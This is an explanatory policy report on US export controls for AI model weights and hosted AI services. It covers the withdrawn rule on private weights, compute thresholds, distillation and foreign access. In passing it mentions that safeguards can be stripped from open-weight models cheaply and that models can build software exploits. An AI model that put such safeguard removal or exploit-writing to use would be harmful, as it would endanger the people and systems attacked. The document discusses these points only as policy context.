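# Controls on AI model weights and hosted AI services: why no US law licenses them, and what the options are

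## How does AI capability cross a border?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who abroad may receive them. The United States uses them to restrict sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. But as of 6 December 2026, no US statute or general rule requires a licence to send a trained AI model abroad, or to let people in other countries use one over the internet.

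Trade in AI has three layers: chips, training data, and the model itself with the services that companies build on it. Binding US rules cover the first two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Since November 2023 it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even when the buyer operates elsewhere, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk.

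An AI model is stored as a file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. Some developers publish the weights (an open-weight model). Others keep them private (a closed-weight model) and usually sell access to the model as a hosted service. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A foreign user can gain AI capability by copying a model's weights, renting computing power to train a model, querying a hosted model, or training a new model on a hosted model's answers.

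### Copying the weights

Even the largest models are fairly small files by the standards of modern networks. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can move that file in about 13 minutes, and a 100-megabit connection can move it in about 22 hours. The file also fits on a pocket-sized drive.

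Chips, unlike weights, have to be shipped as physical goods. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the cost of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, long a standard AI chip, at roughly $1.25 billion, and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, slower chips. Shipments of that size involve factories, freight companies and customs papers. The seller also gives up the chips, whereas a developer that sends out a copy of its weights still has them.

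The file is useless without hardware, but a few chips are enough to run it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold a one-terabyte model. Serving large numbers of customers takes many more, but a group with far too few chips to train such a model could still run a copy of it.

When a developer deliberately sends weights abroad, the government knows only if someone tells it. If weights are stolen, the developer's own security team is the most likely to notice, because it can watch the traffic leaving its servers. Limiting the speed of that traffic gives the team more time. If the servers that store the weights can send out no more than 10 megabits a second, the one-terabyte file takes over nine days to leave. CSIS reports that the US rule of January 2025 on chips and weights, which the government never enforced, would have required limits of this kind from companies seeking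 broad permission to build data centres abroad.

Nobody can reliably take back a copy of a model's weights. A court can order a known recipient to delete the file, but it has no easy way to find out how many duplicates exist. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, a 2026 analysis of US policy, points out that once weights are published, users can run the copies they have downloaded without the original developer's help, so no order to that developer will recall them.

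### Renting computing power

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on someone else's, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service. The customer sends in training data and code and takes away the trained model's weights, while the chips stay where they are. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China appeared able to do this lawfully in the mid-2020s, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as data centres there served the demand.

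A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. BIS announced a threshold of 10^26 operations for its January 2025 controls on weights in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them need about 290 days to reach the threshold.

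A data-centre operator will almost certainly notice a customer who rents 10,000 chips for most of a year. It can see the account, the payments, the number of chips and the hours used, but usually not what the customer is training. The name on the account may also belong to a reseller or a shell company. Governments mostly learn about such customers through the operator or the chip seller. For example, a BIS rule of January 2026 requires applicants for certain chip licences to list any remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places.

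The operator can end the rental at any time, even during a training run. But once the customer has downloaded the weights, ending the rental doesn't help, because the customer can copy them like any other file. BIS raised this concern in its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, which warned companies renting out computing power that a client's trained weights might later go to a country where exporting them requires a licence. The January 2026 rule addresses the same problem through the chips. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will limit the transfer of weights that customers train on them.

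### Querying a hosted model

A user of a hosted model sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. The weights never leave those computers. The user can request anything the model can produce, such as a translation, a working program or a list of flaws in a piece of software, but does not get the means to run the model independently.

The provider can monitor this route more closely than anyone can monitor the other three, because every request passes through its machines and it can keep records. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could study and shut down attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the provider often cannot tell who the user is. An internet address gives a rough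 location, which users can disguise, and does not show nationality.

Access to a hosted model is easy to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, and by the next evening the company had switched both off, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Americans lost access too. Anthropic said it could not technically block only foreign users at short notice, the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The episode is good evidence that a provider can cut off access within about a day, but that cutting off only one group takes preparation. Users kept the answers they had already received.

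### Training on a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a hosted model many questions, saves the replies, and trains a new model on the pairs. The hosted model's weights stay where they are, and the new model has its own. The new model picks up some of the hosted model's behaviour on the kinds of question the developer asked, and the developer still needs chips to train it.

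A million answers of about 750 words each come to roughly 4 gigabytes of text, 1/250 the size of the one-terabyte file above. The provider handles every request, but a question asked to train a model may look just like one from a student or a programmer, and a customer can spread the questions over many accounts. The provider therefore has to infer the purpose from the pattern of requests. Once it does, it can close the accounts, but it has no access to the saved answers or to any model trained on them, and that model's weights can then be sent as a file.

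### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for US controls on civilian technology with military uses. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under this act, and they contain the detailed rules. Other laws cover weapons and nuclear materials, as Fergusson and Kerr (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress.

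In the simplest case, whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's *Part 732*, the chapter of the EAR that guides exporters through the process, begins with these questions.

The answer to the first question depends on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first digit gives a broad category and whose letter gives the type of item. For example, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for closed model weights in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS can also put an item in a temporary entry while it decides on a permanent one. Anything under BIS's jurisdiction that has no entry falls into a residual class, EAR99.

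The exporter then looks up the destination on a chart of countries. If the country is marked, the item needs a licence unless a published exception applies. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction, often with conditions. An item can need a licence because of its end user or end use even where the chart does not require one. These rules, like embargoes on whole countries, also cover items that are not on the control list. A developer that sent its private weights to a barred recipient could therefore break the law even though the list has no entry for weights. Material that a developer has published without restriction is generally outside the EAR.

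ECRA's definition of an export, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, covers any "shipment or transmission" out of the country, so emailing a file abroad counts. It also covers giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company that shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in California has, in law, exported it to Canada. Under BIS's *Part 734*, revealing the code is a release, which can happen through inspection, conversation or writing.

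US jurisdiction also follows an item after it leaves the country, so US rules can bind a data centre in Malaysia. BIS regulates reexports, in which an item moves from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which it stays in the same country but gets a new user or use. The EAR also cover some goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

These definitions fit some of the four routes better than others. A developer that sends weights to a server in Frankfurt has clearly transmitted something out of the country. When a user in Frankfurt queries a hosted model, the developer sends back a few paragraphs of text, and lawyers dispute whether that counts as exporting or releasing the model.

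When its general rules miss a case, BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which requires that company to get a licence for the transactions the letter describes. The letter is binding, unlike those in which BIS only urges caution about a customer. A recipient that goes ahead without a licence violates the EAR and risks administrative or criminal penalties, as Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* explains.

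### What "unlegislated" means

The claim that AI models are unlegislated applies only to statutes and general rules. It is easy to misread because the government has acted on models in other ways, and news reports tend to call any such action "export controls on AI".

ECRA gives the president broad power over exports, and BIS has relied on it in dealing with models, but Congress has not passed a law requiring a licence to send a model abroad or give foreigners access to one. It also has not enacted the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend ECRA to remote use of controlled technology, as the law firm WilmerHale confirmed in November 2026 in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*.

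An agency makes a general rule under a statute, and the rule binds everyone its terms describe. The entry for closed weights was part of such a rule. The rule that removed that entry took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also created a licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries. A general rule therefore now covers rented computing power but not the use of a hosted model.

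The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, which legally binds only the company that receives it. Other developers remained free to serve foreign customers. The letter's reasoning may worry them, since BIS could send them the same letter, but until it does they have no licence to apply for.

Company policy is not law, even when officials have asked for it. Mayer Brown reports that in the same month another developer, at the government's request, released new models first to a small group of partners. This resembled a licensing system, but the developer could have refused without committing an offence under any export rule.

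## Would controls on models and services achieve anything that chip controls do not?

Chip controls limit who can train an advanced model, but they do much less to limit who can use one that someone else has trained. Supporters of controls on weights and hosted services start from this difference, and opponents mostly accept it. The two sides disagree about whether restricting American models would deny foreigners much, given what they can already download.

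### The case for control

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may still be able to open an account on a service that runs a model on them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in a 2026 report that the loophole in the chip rules also exists "at the model layer". It wanted the law to treat remote access to a model's capability as equivalent to an export. But the two measures it recommended to Congress under that heading both deal with rented chips.

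Chip controls do not stop a foreign user from logging in to a hosted model. The abilities that worry officials most are in computer security, where a model might write exploits. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the software's makers never intended, such as taking over a machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. That ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model generally. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate that Mythos was a warning and that similar moments in biology were likely ahead (*AI and the American Dream*, Feith, 2026).

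Theft is also a concern, because someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of a very large training run without needing the chips, staff or failed experiments that went into it. This is a good argument for requiring developers to guard their weights, but a weaker one for export licences, because a thief would ignore the licence requirement.

Smugglers also get round chip controls. Feith cites an estimate that they had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that adversaries will get round any single point of control. It proposes combining limits on training compute, checks on who reaches leading models through the cloud, and rules on which queries people may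 run and at what scale. Getting round all three is harder than getting round one, but perhaps not three times harder, because a shell company that can fool a data centre can probably fool a model provider too.

### The case against

Withholding a product achieves little if the buyer can get something similar elsewhere. In export control, this problem is called foreign availability. Open-weight models make it especially serious because anyone can download them for free. Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, made this argument in June 2026 in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just issued a joint warning about AI. On Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believed that anyone could confine AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning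 users.

Controls also raise compliance costs and may lose US firms market share abroad, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Foreign revenue helps AI developers pay for their next models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an account of a report by the software nonprofit Mozilla, gives figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten most-used models there in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. Yet closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue there in mid-2025. The figures are a year apart, but they suggest that American developers depend on customers who will pay extra for the best models. A broad export rule would remove those models from foreign markets.

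Feith responds that market share in China is the wrong test, because sales there help Chinese firms train better models and then compete in other countries. This argument is persuasive for chips, which the buyer keeps and can use for training. It is less persuasive for a hosted model, unless the customer is using it for distillation. It also does not address customers in allied countries, such as the British and Japanese customers who were cut off along with Chinese ones by the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

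Those customers can go elsewhere. Chatham House argues that American unpredictability gives friendly governments a reason not to depend on AI systems they do not control, and links this to the growth of "sovereign AI" projects. Lauryn Williams of CSIS also sees a commercial threat, warning in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

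The last objection is that files are harder to police than hardware. In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) observed that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes the results far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The committees worried about Chinese models entering the United States, but American weights would be just as hard to trace abroad. The objection does not apply to hosted models, because the provider can switch them off.

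American Action Forum also cites the Cold War, when the United States and its allies jointly restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Those controls delayed the bloc's progress but did not prevent it from getting the technology. If controls on models would do the same, their value depends on how long the delay lasts.

### How far behind are the substitutes?

Evaluators usually measure the gap in months. They take the best open-weight or Chinese model, find an earlier American model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two releases.

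CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used a method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high as DeepSeek's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied a similar method to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

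*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares open-weight with closed models on an index of general ability and tracks hacking skills separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. Mozilla looked at the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take.

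| Evaluator | Date (2026) | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Open-weight models, task length | 4.4 months |
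| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, and eight months behind on CAISI's wider set, which included unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the test's questions. Easy tests also hide differences. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent to GPT-5.5's 100 on one set of competition mathematics, but was 34 points behind on a private programming test.

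For the same reason, small percentage gaps should not cause much reassurance or alarm. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench ranking in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), but that figure cannot be converted into a number of months.

The gap between American and Chinese models also changes over time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort from estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead until Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index behind that ranking,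 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the Chinese lag to reach as much as nine months as the United States curbs chip rental and distillation. If this forecast is right, the substitutes exist partly because those controls were missing, which weakens the foreign-availability argument.

Hacking is an example of how quickly a gap in ability can close. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run any code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

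Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, for which it reported a score of 54.4 per cent on the same benchmark, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The test conditions may have differed, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was well ahead at 78 per cent. But the House Homeland Security Committee reported that in September an American developer also judged Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic had voluntarily withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier, so its restriction delayed public access to a similar model by about five months.

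### What six months buys

Suppose a rule blocks foreign access to a new American model from the day of its release, and an equally good open-weight model appears six months later. The rule delays foreign users by six months, or by four if it takes effect two months after the release. A rule that covered every new model would keep them six months behind for as long as it lasted.

A six-month lag makes a large difference to a model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 5.7 months. At that rate, when the leading model can do a task that takes a human expert three hours, a model six months behind can do one that takes the expert about an hour and a half, and a model nine months behind can do one that takes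 about an hour.

But the cost of a given ability falls quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 when a model comes out would cost about $280 six months later and $77 after a year. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes, which users had not yet received, into working exploits for about $1,000 each. If exploits get cheaper as fast as benchmark answers do, which is not certain, attackers will soon be able to make them in bulk.

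Hardware slows this down a little. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends serving it on at least 64 AI chips. Open-weight models small enough for a single chip perform much worse. But small groups can rent access to the large ones cheaply. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro.

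The delay matters most for defence. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This helps only if defenders can act in that time and have access to the models. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A rule that shuts out all foreigners also delays access for a hospital in Manchester as much as for the gang attacking it.

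Some people value the lead over China because it would let American developers slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. When Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that without a clear answer, getting further ahead will always seem to come first. A control meant to provide time for a slowdown has the same problem, because nobody has said how much time is needed.

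### Keeping a lead, stopping criminals and denying a military

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three aims as one.

A national lead in AI depends mainly on how fast each country can train better models. Chip controls, protecting weights from theft and stopping large-scale distillation all directly affect that speed, but blocking ordinary foreign customers from a hosted model does not. A Chinese accountant who uses an American chatbot may become more productive, but also helps pay for the next American model. The lost-revenue argument is therefore strongest against blocking these customers, because reducing American developers' revenue could shrink the US lead.

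Criminals are a different problem because export rules sort people by nationality and location, and a ransomware gang may include Americans or use stolen American accounts. Identity checks, monitoring and limits on the most dangerous functions can work against users at home and abroad, but only on hosted models. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, which a licence requirement for American models would not have prevented because the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

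With a foreign military, the main concern is who the user is, and the EAR already restrict some users regardless of the item. A military has good reasons not to send its plans to an American company's computers. It would rather run the weights on its own network, so guarding unpublished weights probably matters more than blocking queries. Searching for software flaws is an exception, because a front company could do it through a hosted model without revealing much. A six-month delay in getting a model would make little difference to a ten-year weapons programme, but it could matter a great deal if the newest model had just found a way into an opponent's communications.

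## What did the US rule on model weights do, and why was it removed?

The one general rule the United States has written for model weights applied only to weights that a developer kept private. It was a small part of a much larger rule on AI chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the final days of the Biden administration. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text, took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply.

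BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model for outsiders to reproduce. A model's design and supporting code are often public, or a rival can work them out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. BIS also argued that anyone holding the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of all its capabilities.

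### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. A developer needed a licence to send these weights to any other country, including Canada, unless it could use an exception.

The main exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. These companies could hold the weights almost anywhere, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. A company headquartered elsewhere could not use the exception, even for a data centre in Paris. It needed a licence, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusal.

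The following cases all involve a closed model that the entry covered.

| Case | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| A US developer stores its weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the site meets the security conditions |
| A US developer sends the weights to a British company in London | No licence, on the same condition |
| A US developer sends the weights to an Indian company | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
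| A French developer trains a model in France on Nvidia's advanced chips and sends the weights to an Indian company | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| A Chinese engineer on a US developer's permanent staff works with the weights in California | No licence |
| An Indian company queries the model through an API | No new restriction |

The rule set demanding security conditions, which appear in full in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws. An outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year against a strict federal security standard. The rooms holding the servers could not have windows. Staff had to be vetted, and the weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used.

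The speed limits on outgoing data covered every connection to the weights. A connection fast enough to leak the whole file within six months could be used only for a narrow, reviewed service, such as answering users' questions. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold was about half a megabit a second, which is slower than an ordinary home broadband line.

The French case in the table depends on a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to things made abroad with US technology. BIS treated a foreign data centre as a factory and its chips as major components. If the chips came under US export rules, so did any weights the data centre produced above the threshold. BIS believed nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. The model would stay under US jurisdiction even if someone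 later adjusted or compressed it on other hardware.

The rule warned cloud companies that they might be aiding and abetting a violation if a customer sent model weights abroad without the required licence. Under BIS's instructions, if the American subsidiary of an Indian company rented chips in Virginia to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company should ask whether the subsidiary planned to send the weights abroad. If so, the cloud company should either apply for a licence or tell the subsidiary to get one.

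### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token a model reads in training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The technical notes to 4E091 also derive a figure of six for a simple network.

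Take a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

The rule only just covers this model. If the developer had stopped at 16.5 trillion tokens, the resulting model would have been almost impossible to tell apart from this one in use. But the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25, and the developer could have sent the weights abroad without a licence under this entry.

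The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. Many large models are divided into sections and use only a few of them at a time. A model with one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need only about 5.1 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 17 trillion tokens. That is about a twentieth of the threshold, even though the model's file would be as large as the first model's.

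BIS anticipated that developers might get round the count by training a huge model and distilling it into a small one, whose own training might take only 2 × 10^25 operations. Under the notes to 4E091, if more than a tenth of the small model's training operations used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text. If the first model's weights were private, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. If training the private first model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the small model would count as at least 2.2 × 10^26 and need a licence. But a developer that kept such text to 9 per cent of the training operations would not have had to add anything.

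### The exemption for open models

BIS exempted open-weight models for two reasons. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies and independent safety researchers could use them. It also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption had little practical effect in January 2025.

Companies often train an open-weight model further for a particular job and keep the result private. The entry exempted these models too, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the binding text.) For example, if a company started from an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25, its private version would stay exempt. If it added 4 ×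 10^25, the private version would lose the exemption, and because the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, the company would need a licence to send it abroad.

To allow for foreign availability, the entry also had a second threshold that could change. It exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the number needed to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. In practice, the threshold was the higher of that number and 10^26 operations.

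Suppose matching a new open-weight model would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold would rise to that level, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. If matching a still better open-weight model took 6 × 10^26, the threshold would double. To let developers plan ahead, the threshold could not fall again, even if researchers later found a way to match the same open-weight model with half the computation.

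BIS summarised this as an exemption for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the wording of the entry did not quite achieve that. The threshold depended on how much computation was needed to reach the open model's ability. If a Chinese developer matched a 3 × 10^26-operation American model using only 5 × 10^25 operations, then published both the weights and the method, the number of operations needed would be at most 5 × 10^25. That is below the original threshold, so the threshold would not change. The American developer would still need a licence to export its model, although anyone could download an equally good one. This case is realistic because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and so a strong reason to train efficiently.

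The wording could also have exempted a closed model that was better than every open model. A developer with superior private methods might have trained such a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the threshold had reached 3 × 10^26, the developer could have exported it freely.

### What training compute misses

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Compute is a practical measure because developers decide how much to use before training begins, so they can tell months in advance whether they will need a licence. With a test of ability, they would find out only when the model was finished, and they might be tempted to make it do badly.

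But as methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 could be matched in 2027 by one that took 2.5 × 10^25. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The entry allowed its threshold to rise but not to fall, so it could not be adjusted to include them.

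Training compute is also a poor indicator of what kind of model a developer has made. The entry covered any AI model above the threshold, so a large video generator that could not write code would have needed a licence, while a much smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws would not have needed one.

Later training was another weak point of the rule. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers usually train it further on worked examples and reward it for correct answers. The rule counted these operations, but they can improve a model out of proportion to their number. If a developer used 5 per cent more operations to teach a 9 × 10^25 model to write exploits, the total would reach only 9.45 × 10^25, and the model would still be exempt despite being much more dangerous.

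The rule's entry for model weights, 4E091, took no account of computation at the time of use. A user can get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the user can test each one automatically. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the actual figure would be lower, but the gain can still be large. The danger from a set of weights therefore depends partly on how many chips the recipient has. 4E091 had no way to measure that, though the chip limits in the rest of the rule addressed it indirectly.

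### The objections and the replies

Most of the opposition was to those chip limits, which were set in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Most countries outside the group of 18 allies had a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Certain purchases, including those by companies that BIS had approved in advance, did not count towards the quota. US cloud companies that wanted a general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group.

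Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, since the quotas would have capped its sales in most of the world. Microsoft argued that countries with quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU, because 17 member states, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were not on the list of allies.

The rule's text addresses some of these complaints. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and outside the quota. A country could double its quota by giving the United States security assurances. BIS expected only about 800 additional filings from the whole rule, though this estimate is weak evidence because it leaves out sales that companies would lose or never attempt.

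BIS had a better answer on weights, because the rule did not restrict hosted models. A hospital in India could still have used the best American model through an API, though it could not have kept a copy. Developers would have lost some customers who insist on running a model on their own servers, such as banks and governments with secret data. But most closed-weight developers do not hand over their weights anyway, so their main cost would have been securing their data centres abroad.

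The Trump administration sided with the critics. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS said it dropped the rule because the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with countries relegated to "second-tier" status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

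These reasons fit the chip quotas much better than the control on weights. The list of allies affected both, since a Polish company could not receive controlled weights without a licence. But BIS could have dropped the quotas and kept 4E091, perhaps with a longer list. BIS most likely dropped the control on weights because it was part of an unpopular package, not because officials had decided it was a bad idea in itself.

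### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS said it would publish a formal notice and a replacement later, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

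The announcement did not change the text of the regulation, so 4E091 remained on the control list for the next 18 months. Developers still formally needed a licence to send covered weights abroad, but BIS had said it would not punish anyone who went without one.

On the same day in May, BIS issued guidance warning companies about helping to train models for Chinese customers. Akin Gump notes that a company might need a licence if it knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance covered chips and help with training, and did not replace the general control on finished weights.

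BIS formally removed the controls on weights in its rule of 19 November 2026, whose main purpose was to restrict rented computing power. The new rule deleted 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the exception for allied companies, according to the National Law Review (2026). In it, BIS acknowledged that the old rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. There is therefore no record of how many licences developers would have sought under 4E091, or whether it would have stopped any transfers.

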